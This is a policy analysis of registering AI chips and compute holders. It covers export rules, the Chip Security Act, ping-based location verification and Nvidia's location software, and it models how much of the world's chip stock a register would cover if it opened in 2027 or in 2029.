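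*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can undermine customer checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies. The paper describes a proposal for each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Unless the companies also combined their totals, a customer with accounts at five companies could use almost five times the limit before any of them noticed.

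The export rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries such as China remained largely shut out, and most others faced national caps. Large cloud companies could win approval to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. They would have needed good records to prove they met these limits. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it too complex and bureaucratic.

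The department addressed rented chips again in November 2026 by issuing an interim final rule, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Such a rule can take effect before officials have considered public comments. The November rule is probably the remote-access rule that, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia now applies worldwide.

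### Following a chip from factory to scrap

The most complete designs come from people who want governments to be able to limit or halt AI development, which would require accounting for nearly every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect, developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, and few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds records of who has had custody of each chip, and of the materials and equipment used to make it. It takes most of its eleven mechanisms from the earlier work, so their agreement is not independent support.

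A chip's record would begin at the factory with a serial number. Officials could compare the factory's count of chips made with the designer's count of chips sold, and any difference would need explaining. The next entry would name the first holder. If that holder is a server maker, the entry would be provisional until the server reaches a customer.

For chips that customers already have, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners declare them and that inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. According to the paper, governments could start these inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres, but access on this scale may be politically difficult.

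The safest arrangement is for both the buyer and the seller to report each sale. If a seller reports shipping 500 chips and the buyer reports receiving 300, officials have a reason to investigate, as they do when customs records don't match. The 1851 arsenic law also required two signatures, but both went into the same book, which stayed in the shop, so there were no separate reports to compare.

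Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share f of an owner's listed chips has gone missing and an inspector picks n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips on an owner's list are missing, checking 300 randomly chosen entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the list has 10,000 chips or a million. This works only if the owner doesn't know in advance which chips the inspector will ask to see and has no time to borrow replacements. Sampling from the list also can't reveal unlisted chips, so inspectors need other evidence to find those, such as a building's electricity use or heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments could already use power data to spot large sites, but finds no published figures on how often this would confuse AI training with other heavy computing.

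A chip's record ends with its disposal, a step that is easy to neglect. An owner who can report chips as scrapped without proof can sell them to a smuggler while the records still appear to be in order. The register would need to require a certificate of destruction from someone other than the owner, and to account for chips that the owner takes apart for spares.

None of this bookkeeping requires new chips. Devices that measure how much computing a chip has done would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A government might have reason to wait for these devices if it wants to know what the chips are doing, but not if it only wants a list of holders.

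### How large must a cluster be?

The proposals set very different thresholds for cluster size. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, roughly half a million dollars of hardware, under monitoring. The American order's threshold was more than 6,000 times as high, at 16-bit speeds. The thresholds differ because the order was meant to give the government information about a few leading developers, while the treaty is meant to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model on many small clusters.

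Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any threshold to need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. They suggest that an expert panel test new models and adjust the threshold when one matches an older model's performance with fewer resources. Officials in the 1990s kept raising the threshold for computer exports, but there would be pressure to lower this one. More owners would then have to report, both because the threshold fell and because the average cluster grew.

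### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill on tracking AI chips that has advanced furthest, was close to passing but was not law in early December 2026. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

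The defence bill is an attractive place to attach other measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In October there were still two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the three bills, that congressional leaders had already agreed, and that the text could appear within days. Both chambers must still vote on that text, and its wording could differ from the committee's.

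*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check whether a chip has gone somewhere it is not allowed to be. It could be software, a hardware feature or periodic audits at the customer's site, and the department would decide which to accept.

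The Act therefore covers only the location of chips, and only once they are abroad. An American company that buys 50,000 chips and installs them in Texas would have nothing to report. Since most AI computing power is in the United States, even perfect enforcement would leave most of the world's stock unlisted. The bill as introduced in 2025 allowed the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. If the final text keeps that power and officials use it, they would create a register, but only of exported chips.

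Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two criticisms of the March version. An owner who knows when a "periodic" audit is due could move chips back in time for it, and a year is a long wait. The department could meet the first objection by inspecting at short notice, since the wording doesn't prevent it. The second is harder to dismiss, because at its recent growth rate the stock of AI chips would more than double in a year.

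### Sending inspectors or timing signals

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to locate an exported chip: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning. They judged whether each method was accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether officials could verify its results. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and geolocation that times signals met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some had other faults too.

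Signal timing, or ping-based verification, limits how far away a chip can be by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the signal travelled at most 600 km in total, so the chip is no more than 300 km from the server. A chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, because its reply to a Singapore server would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

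Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key so that another device can't reply in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this key as the main weakness. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to send the replies while the chip was used in China. A chip that never connects to the internet can't reply, so officials have to find out whether it has been stolen, scrapped or switched off.

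To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This result depends on what the scenarios assume about costs and about smugglers' ability to fake replies. The researchers say signal timing has serious limitations, and they recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results. After a missed reply, for example, someone may still have to open the server.

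Neither method identifies the owner. A chip can respond from the same rack in Singapore for years while its ownership passes through three companies, so a register would still need reports of each sale.

### The industry's objections

Chip companies have mostly argued that tracking is untested or would lose them customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that trade groups had earlier complained to Congress that the tracking rules were "burdensome".

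The groups also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it, and says prototypes already run on H100s. The Center's argument is stronger, but a working prototype shows only that chips can report their location when nobody tampers with them. Smugglers will try to defeat the system, and a small trial won't show how often they would succeed.

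Nvidia seems to have been more relaxed in private than the association. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America's summary of the interview adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an interest in the story as a sponsor of the bill, but Nvidia's own products support it. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* had already described optional software that used signal delays to estimate which country a chip was in.

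The objection about customers is more serious. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track, locate and remotely disable its chips, Fortune reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "kill switch". Transformer points out that timing signals to locate a chip requires neither a kill switch nor a secret way into the chip, but a foreign buyer may not trust the distinction. Foster's plans also give buyers some reason to worry that registration will lead to licensing. The original idea he described to Reuters was to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

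### Nvidia begins its own list

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It said the changes would strengthen oversight of how people sell, deploy and access its technology.

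In effect, Nvidia is starting a partial register, though Congress has not required one. It can make reporting a condition of doing business, much as supercomputer makers once kept track of machines through their service engineers. The requirement also covers some neoclouds, whose holdings are hard for outsiders to estimate.

The list still covers only about half a percent of the AI chips that the five biggest designers had shipped by late 2025. American cloud companies and foreign firms that buy chips for their own use are exempt. A smuggler who has already moved chips into China is unlikely to install the software. Nvidia could also drop the requirement if it started to lose sales, so governments that rely on these records have a reason to put it into law.

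### Lists of developers, models and data centres

Several governments have registers of other parts of the AI industry. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires AI developers to register with the state if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. The state's register would therefore list OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their chips, and could leave out chip owners such as CoreWeave. A hardware register would list those owners but might omit developers that rent, so neither register could replace the other.

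China makes companies file details of the algorithms behind many public AI services. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither requirement covers hardware. Malaysia comes closer to recording chip transactions, because since July 2025 anyone exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips from the country has had to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. Chips that are imported and stay in Malaysia require neither.

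Europe's nearest equivalent to a cluster register is a reporting rule in its energy law. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to run roughly 400 H100s and their servers, must report every year who owns and operates the site, where it is, and how much energy and water it uses. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, but the European Union could add that question to the existing form.

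## For which holders of AI chips is early registration still possible?

Early registration is still possible for the largest AI data centres but not for powerful consumer graphics cards. Most other holders fall in between, and for some of them, when registration opens matters less than who keeps the records. In the table, a very large data centre has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, a mid-sized cluster has 1,000 to 100,000, and a small holder has fewer than 1,000. Both the thresholds and the judgements are rough.

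| Holders | Share of eventual stock | Number of owners | Number of sellers | Second-hand market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Early | Early: dozens | Early | Early |
| Mid-sized clusters | Early | Fairly early: hundreds or a few thousand | Mixed | Early until about 2028 |
| Small holders of data-centre chips | Early | Late: perhaps tens of thousands | Late | Turning late |
| Owners of powerful consumer cards | Probably late | Late: probably millions | Late | Late |
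| Renters of computing time | Early | Early for big developers, late for others | Fairly early: cloud companies | Mixed: some renters sublet |
| Lawful holders outside the United States | Early | Mixed | Mixed | Early |
| Holders of smuggled chips | Unclear | Late | Late | Late |

### Large data centres and mid-sized clusters

The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, about 52 million H100-equivalents, would fill at most 520 sites of 100,000 each. Outsiders have already listed many of the large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says its map of individual large sites covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

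The owners of these data centres most resemble American broadcasters in 1927, who were few, had fixed addresses and were known to the government. But broadcasters needed a licence to keep rivals off their wavelength, while data-centre owners would get no comparable benefit from registering unless the government tied it to something like a grid connection or an export permit. A data centre can also grow a lot without changing its address. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so officials would need updates several times a year.

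Mid-sized clusters are more like the factories that governments declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Excluding the big cloud companies, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese firms, owners had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of these chips were in clusters of 5,000, there would be about 680 clusters, far fewer than the 5,000 or so chemical sites open to international inspectors. A cluster of 5,000 H100s is also hard to hide from an electricity company, because with cooling and other equipment it draws about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

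The comparison with chemical plants fails because an owner can dismantle a cluster and sell it in batches, which is rarely practical with a plant. An owner can also split a cluster to stay below a threshold. Early registration of cluster owners is still possible, but it depends on reaching them before they start replacing their first large purchases.

### Small holders and consumer cards

If the same 3.4 million H100-equivalents were in lots of 100, they would belong to 34,000 holders. Small holders are much like Canada's rifle owners in the 1990s, in that they bought from scattered dealers, keep their chips indoors and would gain little by registering them. But unlike rifles, AI chips are usually replaced by better ones within several years, and a handful of designers sold nearly all of them. Officials could therefore register most small holders eventually by recording new chips at sale,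 without searching for old ones.

Consumer graphics cards are more like CB radios. Ordinary shops sell them, and their owners replace and resell them freely and would gain nothing from registration. Nobody seems to know how many are powerful enough to matter, and Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. The cards are also harder to find than CB sets, which inspectors could locate by their signals. A register of owners would probably require processing millions of forms for little use, as the FCC's did. Equipment approval is more promising, because a few manufacturers could limit how well consumer cards work together in large groups.

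### Renters and holders abroad

Timing matters least for renters. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent. A customer register that opened late would miss past users, but it would not have to trace any chips to them, because customers keep none when a rental ends. The closest historical case is the purchase log for cold medicine, which did not stop people from buying at several shops until states linked the logs. Unlike pharmacies, cloud companies can cut off a customer who has already paid. They also keep billing records of which chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now, though each company's records cover only what customers rent from it.

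Most lawful holders outside the United States bought their chips from American designers, who can make reporting a condition of sale. China is the main exception. ChinaTalk reports two estimates of the computing power available to China, including rented chips abroad: about 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on supply, and 2.8 million inferred from demand. The second estimate was made with knowledge of the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

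The nearest precedent is the export of powerful computers in the 1990s, when American inspectors checked one of 191 machines in China. Location software can now check some chips without a visit, but only if the owner installs it, and holders of smuggled chips have good reason not to. They resemble owners of unregistered machine guns before 1968, who would have had to admit a crime in order to register. But owning the chips is legal in China, so the evidence would mainly expose their suppliers. China's government could list these chips, but it has no obvious reason to share the list.

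### Starting in 2027 or 2029

The coverage model gives a rough idea of what a two-year delay would mean for the whole stock. It needs the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of 2027 | 52 million H100-equivalents | 20 million a year earlier, multiplied by 2.6 |
| Growth if the boom continues | 2.5-fold a year until 2029, then 1.5-fold | Recent growth in sales, followed by a guess |
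| Growth if spending levels off | 1.5-fold a year | Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year |
| Retirement | 20% a year | A guess, equal to an average life of five years |
| Existing stock registered on opening day | 80% | All of the five largest owners' 71%, and three-tenths of the rest |
| New stock that sellers record | 95% | A guess that allows for Huawei, smuggling and mistakes |

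The comparison also assumes that the world has a single register and that correct entries stay correct, and it ignores chips retired before 2027. The last column of the next table shows what might happen if delay also made registration harder, so that owners registered only 65% of existing stock and sellers recorded only 90% of new stock.

| | Opens at start of 2027 | Opens at start of 2029 | Opens in 2029 with worse reporting |
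|---|---|---|---|
| **If the boom continues** | | | |
| Unregistered on opening day | 10 million | 65 million | 114 million |
| Coverage at the start of 2031 | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| Unregistered at the start of 2031 | 40 million | 69 million | 128 million |
| **If spending levels off** | | | |
| Unregistered on opening day | 10 million | 23 million | 41 million |
| Coverage at the start of 2031 | 94% | 91% | 83% |
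| Unregistered at the start of 2031 | 17 million | 25 million | 46 million |

The early and late registers would differ most before the late one opens. At the start of 2029, the early register would be missing 21 million H100-equivalents if the boom continued, or 11 million if spending levelled off. Without an early register, the whole stock of 325 million or 117 million, respectively, would be unlisted. By 2031 the two registers' coverage would differ by only three or four percentage points, as long as the delay had not made reporting worse.

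Having sellers record 99% of new chips instead of 95% would help about as much as opening the register two years earlier. If the boom continued, the better records would reduce the number of H100-equivalents missing from the 2027 register in 2031 by 28 million, and opening two years earlier would reduce it by 29 million. The two effects are also similar if spending levels off.

These figures are rough. They assume that the boom continues, which would require the world to spend at least three times as much on AI computing in 2028 as in 2026, or chips to improve faster than they have. No government could pass a law and open a register by January, and the figures for a register that opened late in 2027 would fall between those in the first two columns.

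Officials would have far fewer entries to manage than these totals suggest, because a modern chip counts as several H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's January 2026 data imply that designers shipped about 2.7 million chips in the third quarter of 2025, only 20% more than a year earlier, even though the chips had nearly three times the computing power. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for one of Amazon's chips from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*, so the true number of chips is probably lower.

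### What could close the window

More companies are designing AI chips, but so far this has added few new sellers. Broadcom has started to ship OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and is increasing deliveries of chips for Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom could therefore report all of these chips. Google's decision to sell TPUs to other companies is a bigger change, because Google used to keep them all. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs.

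Resale is likely to grow quickly between 2027 and 2029. Older chips have typically been used to train leading models for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Epoch AI's sales data include about 900,000 H100s and H200s sold in 2023 and 2.7 million sold in 2024. These chips will be four years old in 2027 and 2028, so a register that opened in 2029 could miss the first owners of many of them. Resales may come later, since high rental prices give owners a reason to keep old chips, and some owners will move them to other work instead of selling them.

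Chinese production will probably matter more after 2028 than before. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of advanced memory to ease as its factories expand towards 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's. Until then, a register without Huawei's cooperation would leave out a small but growing share of the world's AI chips.

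The hardest change to measure is how much hardware a dangerous model needs. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. Developers can also spread training over scattered chips. If a task that now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents took only 5,000 in a few years, officials would have to watch mid-sized clusters as well as the largest sites. These trends don't reliably predict when that would happen, because a model that matches the leaders on tests may still have needed a lot of computing power to train.

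### What could keep it open

More companies are designing AI chips, but TSMC still makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, and few companies can supply their memory. Records that start at the factory would therefore still cover most new chips in 2029, unless Chinese production grows much faster than expected.

Power use and cooling equipment help officials find large sites. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling them. The cooling equipment at one Meta site is large enough to see in satellite images. A large data centre is therefore difficult to hide for long, but a yearly filing could still miss a new one for months because it can be built quickly. Ostrovsky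 notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt site into operation in 122 days.

Owners also depend on vendors such as Nvidia for software, repairs and replacement parts, so vendors have a way to keep in contact with them. Large sites depend on vendors most, and owners depend on them less once a chip is old and resold.

Old chips are still a small share of the stock, mainly because sales have grown so fast and only slightly because owners replace their chips. Epoch AI points out that chips sold in the last two years would be a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wore out. If spending levelled off, a late register would lose much of the advantage of old chips being a small share, and replacement would matter more.

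Computing power may also become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in about two and a half years if their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold. Both companies are interested in owning more of the hardware they use, which would add only two large holders to register. Concentration makes it easier to register most of the computing power, but it doesn't help find the small holders.

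### Should governments act now?

Supporters of an early register say that governments should use the present concentration while it lasts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it may be gone by the time devices for monitoring chips have been developed. The paper cites estimates that such devices would not be in widespread use before about 2032, even if work began today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips among the jobs that must start early.

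Some also want a list made before a crisis, because officials would have no time to make one during it. New Zealand's experience of banning guns without a list of them lends this argument some support. ChinaTalk argues that customer records are needed even without a crisis, because the American government can't otherwise tell how China is using or misusing computing power that existing rules are supposed to control.

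Critics reply that a register could soon track the wrong hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in an interview that China already has enough computing power to build leading models, because developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Huang and disputes the claim. Huang was not discussing registers, and Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China. But if large numbers of ordinary chips can replace a few advanced ones, a list of advanced chips will leave out much of the relevant hardware.

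Critics also fear that reporting costs will favour large companies, and that registration will prepare the way for stricter controls. A threshold of 1,000 chips would spare most small firms the cost, although many neoclouds would still have to report. Some supporters of registration do want stricter controls. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines chip registers with licences and with limits that would stop a chip after a set amount of computing. Whether a particular government would follow such a plan is a political question that the older registers don't settle. New York's car register gained some features of a licence within two years, while the FCC gave up licensing CB users altogether.

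The answer depends largely on several disputed facts. If danger begins at a certain amount of computing power, and that amount is falling quickly, the case for acting early is strong, but a register might not work for long. If danger comes mainly from matching the leading developers, large sites will matter most for years, and officials could probably still register them in 2029. The answer also depends on how many chips first owners sell in 2027 and 2028, and to whom, but nobody publishes good figures on such sales.

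The disagreement over privacy, competition and later controls is partly about values, so better data won't end it. But the disagreement applies much more to requiring owners to register than to records that manufacturers and sellers keep.

### Recording serial numbers first

A government could start by requiring designers and server makers to record each new chip's serial number and first user. Owners would have nothing to file, and nobody would need to decide yet which clusters are dangerous. If this began at the start of 2027 and older chips were left out, the records would cover 85% of computing power by the start of 2029 if the boom continued and 67% if spending levelled off, before allowing for resales. A full duty on owners starting on the same day would cover 93% and 91% in the same two cases.

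Serial numbers alone would therefore provide most of the coverage during a boom but noticeably less in a slowdown. Designers' past sales records could narrow the gap, though many will list a server maker instead of the final owner. The records would also omit renters and become less accurate as chips changed hands. A full duty on owners to register would handle resale better, but it would cost more and meet more resistance, and officials would first have to set the threshold.

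Recording the serial numbers of AI chips makes it easier to require reports from their owners later, so a government can do both. A government that recorded serial numbers from 2027 and decided in 2029 to require reports would already have a name on record for most of the chips. The main risk of starting with serial numbers is that the government postpones the owner reports for too long. Owners of mid-sized clusters would be the most useful to add early, ideally before the chips they bought in 2024 start to change hands around 2028.
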